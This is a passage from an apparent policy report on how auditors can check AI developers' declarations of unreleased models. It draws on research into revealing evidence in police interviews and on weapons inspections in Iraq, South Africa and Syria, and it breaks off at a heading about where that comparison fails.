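### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

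Staff can reveal things that leave no public trace. An engineer may know a model's nickname, who uses it and what it does better than the public version, but may have heard only rumours about how much computing power went into it. The interviewer should therefore record separately what the person saw, what colleagues told them and what they worked out for themselves. Dates matter too, because somebody who left in August can't know whether the company still had the model on September 30.

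If the company arranges the interviews, it knows who spoke and may have prepared them. A whistleblower who contacts the auditor privately avoids these problems but may have a grievance or an incomplete view. An account from someone with a grievance may still be true, but the auditor has reason to look for a document or a second witness to support it. Legal protection for whistleblowers varies, so the auditor has to consider the risk to them before using anything they provide.

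### Grading each claim

These sources are often good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so the auditor should grade each claim rather than each source. For example, OpenAI's manuscripts leave little doubt that an unreleased model exists, but not all of the proofs in them are reliable. NATO intelligence services make a similar distinction, grading the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. The scheme below is an illustration for AI inventories and has no track record.

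| Question | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable is it? | An official record, or a first-hand account that independent evidence supports | One credible first-hand account, or an estimate with stated assumptions | A rumour, or a report of unknown origin |
| How precisely does it identify an item? | It fits only one model or variant | It fits a few related models | It suggests only that some model may exist |
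| Would revealing it expose a person or a secret? | It would probably identify someone or reveal a serious secret | It would narrow the possible sources to a small group | It is public, or hundreds of people could have supplied it |

The auditor shouldn't combine these grades into one score. A precise, reliable account that could get somebody fired would get the same average as a vague newspaper story, but the auditor should use the two very differently.

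An evidence register is the auditor's record of these claims and grades. Here is an invented one for the Heron company.

| No. | Claim | Source | Reliability | Precision | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of Heron 3 without refusals existed by March 2026 | Heron 3's system card | High | High | Low |
| 2 | Engineers use a coding tool called "Sparrow", which runs on a model newer than Heron 3 | Source A, a former engineer who used it | Medium | High | High |
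| 3 | The company writes software with an unreleased model | News article; Source A says they spoke to the reporter | Medium, but adds nothing to row 2 | Medium | Low |
| 4 | The main data centre could have supplied 2 × 10^26 operations over the summer | Estimate from its electricity supply | Medium | Low | Low |
| 5 | A subsidiary had at least one chemistry model in May 2026 | The subsidiary's conference paper | High | Medium | Low |

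The auditor can safely mention the system card and the conference paper, which the company will expect them to have read. Sparrow is a better item to hold back. If the company lists Sparrow without prompting, that is some evidence of openness, and the auditor never has to mention Source A.

### Protecting the source

If the company leaves Sparrow out, the auditor has to ask about it in a way that doesn't lead back to Source A. The auditor can show the company the news article without revealing anything new, though the article adds no weight to the engineer's account. The auditor can also ask a routine question, such as which model each internal coding tool runs on. Asking every developer this question is safest, since an unusual question could itself be a clue.

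A detail is more likely to expose its source when few people know it. About 300 engineers use Sparrow, so its nickname alone wouldn't identify anyone, but perhaps ten people know which checkpoint it runs on. Details that are harmless separately, such as a nickname, a date and a team's name, can also identify someone when combined. A company that suspects a leak could give different staff different names for the same project and wait to see which one the auditor repeats.

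The register should therefore refer to people only by code letters, with their identities in a separate file that few members of the audit team can open. The auditor and each source should agree in advance on what the auditor may reveal. Some evidence may be too dangerous to show at any stage, and it is better to decide this before the auditor finds an omission in the developer's list and is tempted to use the evidence.

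Companies also have legitimate secrets. The auditor might be able to safely discuss evidence about a confidential government project with the chief executive but not with the employee who fills in the form. If the evidence came from a business partner under a nondisclosure agreement, the auditor may need the partner's consent to use it at all.

### Counting one source once

Business Standard, The Indian Express and Engadget all reported on OpenAI's October manuscripts. All three articles rely on OpenAI's announcement, so they count as one piece of evidence that the model exists. Mathematicians who checked the proofs provided separate evidence about what the model can do.

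Counting copies of the same report as separate evidence can make a weak case look strong. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a hidden model, and then receives a report that is four times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't. The chance rises to 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 80%, but if the second report just repeats the first, the chance should stay at 50%.

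To find out whether reports are independent, the auditor can ask where each person got the information and look for shared wording or mistakes. Some reports are only partly independent. Two employees who saw the same presentation can each confirm what the presenter claimed, but if the presenter was wrong about the model, both employees would be wrong too. When the auditor can't trace the origins of two reports, it is safer to count them as one.

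### Fixing the register before the first request

The auditor should finish the register and have it time-stamped before asking the company anything. Otherwise, after reading about a model in the declaration, they may mistakenly believe they already knew about it. They may also be tempted to give an old rumour a higher grade once they see that the company hasn't listed the model. And if they chose the held-back items after seeing the list, they could make the company look perfectly honest by choosing only items it had included, or thoroughly dishonest by choosing only items it had left out.

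A cryptographic hash lets the auditor prove later what the register contained, without showing it to anyone beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different string. The auditor sends the hash to a neutral party, who records when it arrived. If the company disputes what the auditor knew, the neutral party can recalculate the hash from the register and confirm that nobody has altered it. The auditor should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, the company could guess the contents of a short register and check its guesses against the hash.

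A dishonest auditor could prepare several registers and later produce the most convenient one, so the neutral party should accept only one per audit. Evidence that arrives later can go into a dated supplement. It may still reveal a gap, but the auditor shouldn't count it among the items held back from the start.

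## What interview experiments show about when to reveal evidence

Once the register is fixed, the auditor has to decide when to show the developer each item in it. Psychologists have studied the same decision in police interviews for about twenty years, mostly by asking volunteers to commit a pretend crime and then questioning them about it.

### Asking first and revealing later

*Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) is an early work on the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) technique, which is based on the idea that a person with something to hide decides what to say by guessing what the interviewer already knows. *How to Make Perpetrators in Denial Disclose More Information About Their Crimes* (Tekin, Granhag and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a guilty suspect who visited a building on a Sunday evening. He leaves out the visit if he thinks the interviewer doesn't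 know about it, but mentions it if he thinks the interviewer probably does, because a denial would only damage his credibility. An innocent person usually has no reason to make this calculation and just describes the evening.

The interviewer therefore asks for a full account before revealing anything, then asks questions that touch on the evidence without giving it away. If a camera filmed the suspect in the building, the interviewer might ask where he spent the evening, whether he went near the building, and whether he had ever been inside it. The interviewer mentions the camera only after these questions have ruled out the innocent explanations the suspect could otherwise give for being there.

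Researchers compare three timings. Early disclosure means showing all the evidence before asking about it, late disclosure means waiting until the person has given an account, and gradual disclosure means revealing the evidence bit by bit during the interview. *A better way to disclose evidence*, an article in the police magazine Blue Line, reports that many investigators show all or much of their evidence at the start, presumably hoping for a quick confession. But most of the 224 investigators in England and Wales surveyed for *One Way or Another?* (Walsh, Milne and Bull, 2015) favoured gradual disclosure.

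### One item framed four ways

An interviewer can also reveal a single item gradually. With the Evidence Framing Matrix, the interviewer varies how strong a source they cite and how precisely they describe what it shows. The invented example below uses the conference paper about a chemistry model from Heron's subsidiary.

| | Low precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | "We have information that someone in your group works on scientific models." | "We have information that your subsidiary had a chemistry model in May 2026." |
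| **Strong source** | "A published paper describes a scientific model from your group." | "Your subsidiary's conference paper describes a chemistry model it had in May 2026." |

All four statements are true and are based on the same paper. The auditor would start with the top-left statement and end with the bottom-right one, letting the company respond after each. An honest company that had forgotten the subsidiary could correct its list after the first hint. A company hiding the model might first deny doing any scientific work, then admit to a small project, and finally have to explain the paper. By then, its answers would have contradicted the evidence and each other.

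Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, ran the first test of the matrix. They randomly assigned 195 people to be guilty or innocent of a mock theft and to an interview that revealed the evidence early, late, or in steps of increasing strength and precision. They counted how often people contradicted the evidence or changed their own story. Guilty and innocent people differed most in the stepwise interview, especially in how often they contradicted the evidence. Revealing the evidence late but all at once produced a smaller but still significant difference.

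A newer method, proximity-based disclosure, orders the evidence by how close it places the suspect to the crime. In an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones give the example of a mailroom theft. The interviewer first says that the suspect was on the second floor, then that they were in the mailroom, and then that they touched the mailbox. The method is partly meant to test the evidence, since the suspect may have a good explanation for it. It suits auditors because their evidence may be wrong.

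The method's developers tested it by having American investigators interview a mock suspect before and after training. After training, the investigators were less likely to bluff or ask leading questions, and more likely to explore innocent explanations and collect reliable information. The CREST article gives no figures and mentions no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Jones also runs a company that trains interviewers.

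### Catching contradictions

The timing of disclosure affects both whether the interviewer catches a contradiction and whether they learn something new, but the evidence is stronger for contradictions. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) pooled the existing experiments and found that guilty people contradicted the evidence more often than innocent people. Guilty people also contradicted it more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early.

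However, they advise considerable caution about the size of some effects, because they found signs of small-study effects, where smaller experiments tended to report larger effects. This can happen when small experiments with weak results go unpublished. The direction of the findings is therefore more reliable than any exact figure.

Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) cites an estimate of 1.83 for the difference in how consistent guilty and innocent people's statements are with the evidence in SUE interviews. That is about as large as the height difference between men and women, and it would still be large if the true figure were half that.

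It is less clear whether gradual or late disclosure is better for catching lies. In *Helping to sort the liars from the truth-tellers* (2013), 30 members of the public watched recorded interviews and judged truthfulness most accurately when the interviewer had revealed the information gradually. The liars also found those interviews the most mentally demanding. But gradual disclosure gives liars a chance to adapt. In an experiment by Tekin's team, people contradicted an average of 1.72 of the three pieces of evidence about one part of a mock crime. After the team confronted them with that evidence, the average fell to 1.24 for the next part. An interviewer who only wanted to catch lies might see this as a loss, but the same change could lead people to reveal something the interviewer didn't know.

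### Getting new information

New information matters more for an inventory. If the Heron company leaves Sparrow off its list, the auditor learns that the list is incomplete, but they already knew about Sparrow. They most need to hear about models they have no evidence of.

Researchers have studied when to reveal evidence using mock crimes in three parts. The interviewer has evidence about the first two parts but not the third. They ask about the first part, reveal the evidence, point out any contradictions, and do the same for the second part before asking about the third. By then, the suspect may have noticed that the interviewer knew more about the first two parts than they let on, and may assume the same about the third. All the participants were guilty, because earlier work had found that innocent people are open whatever the interviewer does.

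*Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects* (Serra Tekin and others, 2015) describes the first such experiment, which had 90 participants. Those whom interviewers confronted with their contradictions admitted more about the third part than those who saw all the evidence early. They also admitted more than those who never saw any evidence, which suggests that an interviewer can gain by revealing some of what they know. Even so, almost half of the confronted participants withheld information about the third part.

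In the 2016 experiment, Tekin and colleagues had 75 students and staff at a British university prepare a pretend attack by collecting a key, e-mailing a stolen file and leaving a package behind a lift. One group faced the same kind of confrontation, a second group also had to explain each contradiction, and a third saw all the evidence at the start.

The people who saw the evidence early gave accounts that matched 92% of the evidence about the first part of the crime and 88% of the evidence about the second. They then admitted only 28% of the details of the third part, where the interviewer had shown them nothing. Auditors should worry that a developer that saw the whole register in advance could likewise admit what is in it and withhold much of the rest.

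The researchers expected that giving people a chance to explain contradictions would help, but it didn't clearly do so. The sixteen people who explained at least one contradiction went on to admit an average of 4.38 of the eight details about the third part, while the seven who explained none admitted an average of 1.43. Tekin and colleagues suggest that these seven had given up on being believed. But the researchers couldn't randomly choose who would explain, so the seven may instead have been less willing to talk from the beginning.

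May, Granhag and Tekin (2017), in *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, tried a gentler version with 88 people in Germany. In the confrontational interviews, the interviewer told suspects they were obviously withholding information and moved on before they could reply. In the gentler ones, the interviewer began by saying that if the suspect was innocent, it was the interviewer's job to show it. The interviewer then described each contradiction neutrally and paused for the suspect to comment. The table gives the results of both experiments.

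| Experiment | Type of interview | New details revealed, on average | Significantly more than with early disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekin and colleagues | Confrontation | 4.64 of 8 | Yes |
| | Confrontation, with explanations | 3.68 of 8 | No |
| | Early disclosure | 2.28 of 8 | – |
| May and colleagues | Gentle, with a chance to comment | 5.59 of 11 | Yes |
| | Confrontation | 4.20 of 11 | No |
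| | Early disclosure | 3.79 of 11 | – |

These results are promising but inconsistent. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the benefit of confrontation over early disclosure has a d of about 1.0 in the 2016 experiment and less than 0.2 in the 2017 one. Each group had only 25 to 30 people, so chance could explain much of the difference. In the 2017 experiment, the difference between the gentle and confrontational interviews was not statistically significant. When May and colleagues combined those two interview groups and compared them with early disclosure, that difference wasn't significant either.

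The psychological explanation is also uncertain. In the 2016 study, people in the confrontation group who thought the interviewer knew more about the third part also admitted much more about it. In the 2017 study, this relationship was weak across the whole sample and not significant within any group. People may have opened up partly because the interviewer treated them well.

*The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* reports a larger experiment, with 300 participants. Its researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly assigned each participant to an interviewer who challenged every contradiction, challenged only the serious ones, or asked the same questions but revealed no evidence. The interviewers never directly accused anyone of lying. Challenging every contradiction produced more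 new information than revealing no evidence (d = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.75), a difference of about 0.6 details out of five. When interviewers challenged every contradiction, 26% of participants revealed nothing new, compared with 43% when interviewers showed no evidence. Challenging only serious contradictions did not clearly increase new information.

This experiment is probably the best guide to the likely size of the effect, which is modest. A quarter of the people still revealed nothing about the part that the interviewer couldn't check. The experiment compared the method with revealing no evidence, so it doesn't show how much better the method is than early disclosure.

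Srivatsav, Granhag and colleagues found a contrary result in *What to reveal and what to conceal?*, which reports two experiments with 140 and 216 people. In both, guilty people revealed harmless details and withheld incriminating ones, regardless of how the interviewer disclosed the evidence. If a developer behaves the same way, the auditor may get a longer list of minor models without the one that matters. The auditor therefore shouldn't treat the number of new entries as a measure of openness.

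Evidence from real interviews is consistent with the benefits of waiting but can't prove them. Tekin and colleagues cite a study by Dave Walsh and Ray Bull, who found that suspects gave more comprehensive accounts when police disclosed evidence gradually or late. But skilled interviewers may be more likely to use those methods, and it's unclear how much of what the suspects said was new. In an overview, Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and Deeb (2025) call SUE effective both for detecting lies and for obtaining information, but the experiments support the claim about lies much better.

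### Interviewees who know the technique

A company can read about SUE before the audit begins. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2016) tested this problem by telling some mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. The concern was that guilty people would volunteer more to look innocent. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* describes a similar pattern in the wider research, in which guilty suspects who realise that the interviewer may have contradicting evidence often give a fuller story that accounts for it, without admitting guilt.

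For the police, this makes a contradiction a less reliable sign of guilt, because a well-prepared liar produces fewer of them. This is less of a problem for an auditor, because if the Heron company lists Sparrow only out of fear that the auditor might know about it, the list is still more complete. It would therefore make sense for the auditor to tell developers that it holds evidence and won't reveal it all at once. But a calculating company would add only the models that could plausibly have leaked. It could still leave out a model known to five trusted people, and its otherwise thorough list would make that omission harder to suspect.

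### From a suspect to a company

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and university staff. In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, they answered questions for less than ten minutes on average and stood to lose £5, €10 or course credit. Tekin and colleagues argue that real suspects would care more about appearing innocent, so the technique might work even better on them. But real suspects also have more to lose from an admission, and Srivatsav and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter more than the wish to appear innocent.

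*The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* lists three conditions for its method: the person must be willing to talk, the person must want to appear innocent, and the interviewer must have real evidence. A cooperating developer can meet the first two, and the auditor's register can supply the evidence. The method may fail if the company openly says that it has a model it won't describe. The company is then no longer trying to convince the auditor that there is nothing to find, so contradictions put little pressure on it.

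Unlike a suspect, a company usually answers in writing, after lawyers have reviewed the draft. Careful lawyers will remove contradictions and may replace clear statements with vague ones, such as "the company conducts research on a range of models". They will also ask to see the auditor's evidence before the company answers. English courts have let the police refuse such requests. *How the timing of police evidence disclosure impacts custodial legal advice* describes an appeal in which the court held that full disclosure would "threaten seriously to handicap legitimate police enquiries". Courts can also draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. An auditor working under a contract can't rely on these rules, so the contract should say that the auditor may withhold evidence.

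One advantage of written answers is that they make omissions harder to excuse. A suspect who doesn't mention visiting a building may have forgotten the visit or thought it unimportant. A company that has signed a list as complete, under a clear definition of what belongs on it, can less easily make either excuse.

The largest problem with applying these experiments to audits is probably that an honest company makes more mistakes than an innocent suspect. Innocent people in the experiments knew what they had done and had little reason to leave anything out. Nobody at a large developer knows about every model, and the person who fills in the form may never have heard of a subsidiary's project. The US agencies' AI inventories show that innocent gaps can be common.

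An omission is stronger evidence of hiding when honest companies rarely make it. For example, suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding models, and that a company doing so would omit a particular item the auditor knows about but hasn't revealed 80% of the time. If honest companies would omit the item only 5% of the time, its absence raises the auditor's estimate from 20% to 80%. If poor records lead honest companies to omit it 40% of the time, the estimate rises only to 33%.

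Giving the company time to search its records can reduce honest mistakes, which makes any remaining gap more informative. But it also helps a dishonest company work out what the auditor knows. The company can check which papers mention a model, who has left and what it has told regulators, whereas a mock suspect in an experiment had to guess within minutes. Time also removes the mental strain that liars reported in the 2013 experiment on gradual disclosure, so the experiment's result is unlikely to apply to written answers.

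When many staff know the truth, a company can have them agree on one story, but it must then trust all of them to keep to it. The auditor can question them separately, and a contradiction between two of their accounts may reveal as much as a contradiction between an account and the register.

Finally, the company will meet the auditor again. After the first audit, it knows which models the auditor found out about and which they missed. If the auditor missed a hidden model, the company has learned that hiding it worked. The experiments depended on people learning within a single interview that hiding information doesn't work. States under weapons inspection also have lawyers, archives and repeated inspections, so they are a closer comparison to the company than a student who stole a file for an experiment.

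Some findings should still apply. A company that sees all the evidence first can fit its list to it, and with lawyers' help it would do this better than a nervous suspect. Asking for the list before revealing evidence should therefore expose more gaps with companies too. The advice to describe a discrepancy neutrally and invite a reply is also sensible. There is little evidence that this produces more information, but it is easy to do and protects a company that has made an honest mistake. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025) recommends training interviewers to adapt these methods to the situation instead of following a fixed protocol, and an auditor has even more reason to adapt them.

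An auditor shouldn't count on the gain in new information, which is modest even among volunteers with little at stake and depends on the company overestimating what the auditor knows. The auditor also shouldn't bluff to encourage that overestimate. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* rules out bluffs and false evidence, and Tekin and colleagues warn that even confronting people with unverified information can lead to false admissions. A company that caught an auditor bluffing would also have good reason to doubt the auditor's next claim.

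A mock audit could test whether the interview findings apply to AI developers. Researchers could form teams of four, including a lawyer, and give each team the records of an imaginary AI developer. Some teams would have to hide a model, while others would be honest but have messy records. The auditors, who wouldn't know which teams were which, would reveal their evidence early, gradually or late. The teams would answer in writing over several days and then go through a second audit. The researchers would count the gaps the auditors exposed, the models teams volunteered that the auditors hadn't known about, and the honest teams the auditors wrongly suspected.

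Such a study would need about 70 hiding teams for each timing, or roughly 840 people for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 between two of the timings. Honest teams would add to that total. As a smaller first step, a real developer could let a few employees create a harmless test model and try to keep it off the company's list, while an auditor with some evidence of the model tries different ways of asking about it.

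## What weapons inspectors did with incomplete declarations

Iraq, South Africa and Syria each had to tell international weapons inspectors what they held, and each first declaration left out something important. Inspectors eventually accepted South Africa's account, but they never accepted Iraq's and still don't consider Syria's complete.

### Iraq and the missing growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. A second resolution demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of the programmes, and Iraq submitted several documents under that title over the years. At first it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

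UNSCOM initially had little evidence to the contrary. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* describes visits to nearly 80 places, including breweries, dairies and university laboratories, which produced only "shreds of hard evidence". CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, mentions a 1994 report which concluded that UNSCOM knew everything about Iraq's biological work and that any new data would concern technical omissions. The report also ruled out the Al Hakam factory as a weapons site because it lacked proper containment, but Al Hakam turned out to be Iraq's main plant for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

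UNSCOM made progress when it switched from looking for weapons to adding up Iraq's purchases. In autumn 1994 it tried to match Iraq's imports of equipment and growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, with their known uses. Iraq had bought far more growth media than its claimed medical use required, and the documents it offered to explain this were forged. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the quantity in question at 17 tonnes. The discrepancy gave the inspectors a specific amount for Iraq to explain, though it didn't prove that Iraq had made a weapon.

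On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them in weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also led inspectors to Kamel's farm, where they collected more than half a million pages of documents that Iraq blamed him for hiding.

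The documents also embarrassed the inspectors. In June, UNSCOM had reported a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes and, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, had said that the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment. In October, the UN acknowledged in a report that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's declarations and that UNSCOM would have to revise some of its assessments.

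Iraq wrote new disclosures, but UNSCOM never accepted the biological one. According to a UN report of January 1999, the declaration gave no firm basis for even presenting a balance of Iraq's biological materials. By then the inspectors had left the country. Their successors, UNMOVIC, arrived in November 2002, and the United States and its allies invaded four months later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons at about the same time.

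### South Africa's operating records

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear facilities and material. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but South Africa didn't mention that much of it came from nuclear bombs it had secretly dismantled. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, officials melted the bomb material into ingots and presented them as the opening inventory.

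The treaty didn't require South Africa to reveal past weapons work, so its declaration could be correct and still omit the uranium's link to that work. The inspectors suspected a weapons programme anyway, partly because the country held so much weapons-grade metal. They had to find out whether South Africa had produced more uranium than it declared.

Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. The uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one of the two, so an inspector who knows the other quantities can calculate the amount of product:

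product = feed × (share in feed − share in waste) ÷ (share in product − share in waste)

According to the IAEA's 1992 report, its team calculated balances of this kind and audited the plants' accounting and operating records. Measurement error limits how precise such a balance can be. In an invented example, a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a 90% enriched product, and its owner declared 450 kilograms.

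| Uranium-235 in the waste | Product the plant should have made | Difference from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 469 kg | 19 kg missing |
| 0.30% | 458 kg | 8 kg missing |
| 0.31% | 447 kg | 3 kg too much |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the waste measurement changes the answer by 11 kilograms. The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so small errors over many years could add up to what looks like a hidden arsenal.

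The operating records helped to narrow the range by showing when the plants had run. For example, a chemical accident stopped production at the smaller plant in 1979, so an inspector who assumed that it had run continuously would have searched for uranium that was never produced. The PNNL recollection attributes the whole completeness check to luck, because South African staff had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of operating records.

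In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled a "limited nuclear deterrent". It had planned seven devices and completed six. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos of the IAEA's inspection department write in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) that the agency added weapons specialists to its team and widened the team's mandate to cover the weapons programme. South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archived briefing on the inspections. The specialists therefore couldn't examine a bomb or its design.

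*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a report from the peace research institute SIPRI, describes how South Africa invited the IAEA to all the sites of its former nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors interviewed the people who had run the plants and built the devices, and traced the uranium from the enrichment plant to the weapons makers and back. The records gave quantities, the staff could explain figures that looked odd, and the inspectors could check those explanations at the sites. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, and that nothing suggested the inventory was incomplete.

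South African officials later said they had kept the bombs secret for so long partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. An AI developer could likewise keep an embarrassing model secret after seeing an auditor treat a competitor harshly for volunteering one.

### Syria's declaration after twelve years

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world, it first disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, verified only the destruction of the chemicals Syria had declared, but Al-Bab notes that people on social media then claimed that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

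In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. The team compared the declaration with documents, interviews and samples from Syrian sites, and asked the government to explain the differences. In 2016 the OPCW's director-general complained that many of the answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". By October 2024, the team had documented 26 issues and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the amendments still did not satisfy the OPCW.

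Pressure from other governments did not get Syria to complete its declaration. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites the following March. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, published in May 2026, gives the latest official count. Seven of the 26 issues are resolved and 19 remain open. The report also lists 26 declared locations and estimates that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of these others. At least four could belong on the declaration, and samples from buried,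 decaying barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

That month, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June, the new government submitted three amendments covering a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all unfilled.

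The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July without certifying that the list was complete. SNHR points out that on the same day, the Executive Council adopted a destruction plan and agreements to inspect two storage sites. Discoveries have continued since. In November, the OPCW's director-general told its annual conference that a team had just identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from Syria's state news agency, SANA.

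Russia, Assad's longtime ally, disputes the OPCW's approach. In September, its UN ambassador accused the organisation of dragging out the process to find "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The bombs found in May make it hard to argue that the search was pointless. But the ambassador also demanded clear, verifiable evidence for each finding, which is reasonable whoever asks for it. The nineteen open issues do not necessarily point to hidden stockpiles, and Al-Bab accepts that some of Syria's early omissions may have been unintentional.

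### When an amendment is reassuring

A corrected list is more convincing if it includes things inspectors could not have forced the government to admit. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs and had no duty to mention them. Its announcement went well beyond anything the IAEA had proved, and the access that followed let inspectors check it. Iraq's admission in July 1995 was much closer to the evidence. The growth media made it difficult to deny producing biological agents, so Iraq admitted producing them but still denied having biological weapons.

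Iraq's admissions in August went much further, probably because it couldn't tell what Kamel would reveal. The interview experiments were designed to create the same uncertainty. A large amendment can therefore be a response to fear of exposure. An AI auditor should compare a company's amendment with everything the company might expect the auditor to discover, as well as with what the auditor has revealed.

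The auditor should also record where each lead came from, as the Syrian amendments of June 2026 show. They covered much of what inspectors had found a month earlier, after the new government had opened the sites and supplied documents. Without a record of that help, the government would seem to have admitted only what it had to. Similarly, if the Heron company gives the auditor its storage logs and the auditor finds an unlisted model in them, the company deserves some credit for the discovery even though it amended the list afterwards.

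Credit for handing over material should depend on how useful the material is, because a company can easily supply a huge archive that omits the important file. Syria's foreign minister said in October that his government had supplied more than 100,000 documents (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). That figure is less informative than which weapons and sites inspectors have confirmed.

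Syria's openness also followed a change of leadership. The new officials could correct the omissions much more easily because they could blame them on their predecessors. An auditor could likewise ask for a fresh declaration whenever a developer gets a new chief executive or owner, and give the new managers a period to fix the old list without a penalty.

### Lost records are not hidden weapons

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not later document how many. Inspectors subtracted the number of weapons they could confirm as destroyed from the number they believed Iraq had made, and called the remainder "unaccounted for". That remainder could include weapons that Iraq had secretly destroyed, used in its war with Iran, miscounted or kept. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against assuming that unaccounted-for chemical agent existed,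 though he didn't rule it out. The American and British governments were much less cautious and made the supposed stockpiles their main public argument for the invasion.

The inspectors' suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had denied a real programme for years, supported the denial with forged documents, and hidden its archive. After inspectors discovered this, Iraq had trouble convincing anyone even when it told the truth. Kamel told inspectors in 1995, after he defected, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his statement couldn't replace the missing records.

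Assuming the best was not safe either. The inspectors were too trusting in 1994, when they reported that they expected no more surprises about Iraq's biological work, and again in June 1995. It makes more sense to distinguish false records from missing ones. The forged papers about growth media were evidence of deception, because an honest importer has no reason to forge them. The missing destruction records were much weaker evidence, because the inspectors would have lacked reliable paperwork whether Iraq had secretly destroyed the material or secretly stored it.

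An AI auditor can apply the same distinction to computer logs. Edits made after the company agreed to the audit need a thorough explanation, but a gap may mean nothing if the logs expired under a deletion schedule that the company adopted two years earlier. Either way, the auditor should report unexplained computing time separately from any evidence of a hidden model, and explain the difference. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake "We cannot explain 8% of the computing time", which is a finding about records, for a claim that a secret model exists.

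UNMOVIC started from lists of unresolved issues that earlier bodies had compiled, but it also went back to Iraq's original declarations and added newer information, according to an UNMOVIC document. An auditor who inherits a list of gaps should likewise read the evidence behind each one, because a tentative doubt can start to look like an established fact after several reports have repeated it.

Requests to preserve evidence can prevent some losses. The OPCW has asked Syria to preserve suspected sites, documents and electronic devices, and an auditor could require a developer to suspend routine deletion of relevant records from the day they agree on the audit. These requests can fail even when a government cooperates. After inspectors visited sites near Aleppo in January 2026, the Syrian army had to investigate the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from one of them. It is too early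 to call this concealment, but the OPCW can't treat the cylinders as accounted for.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

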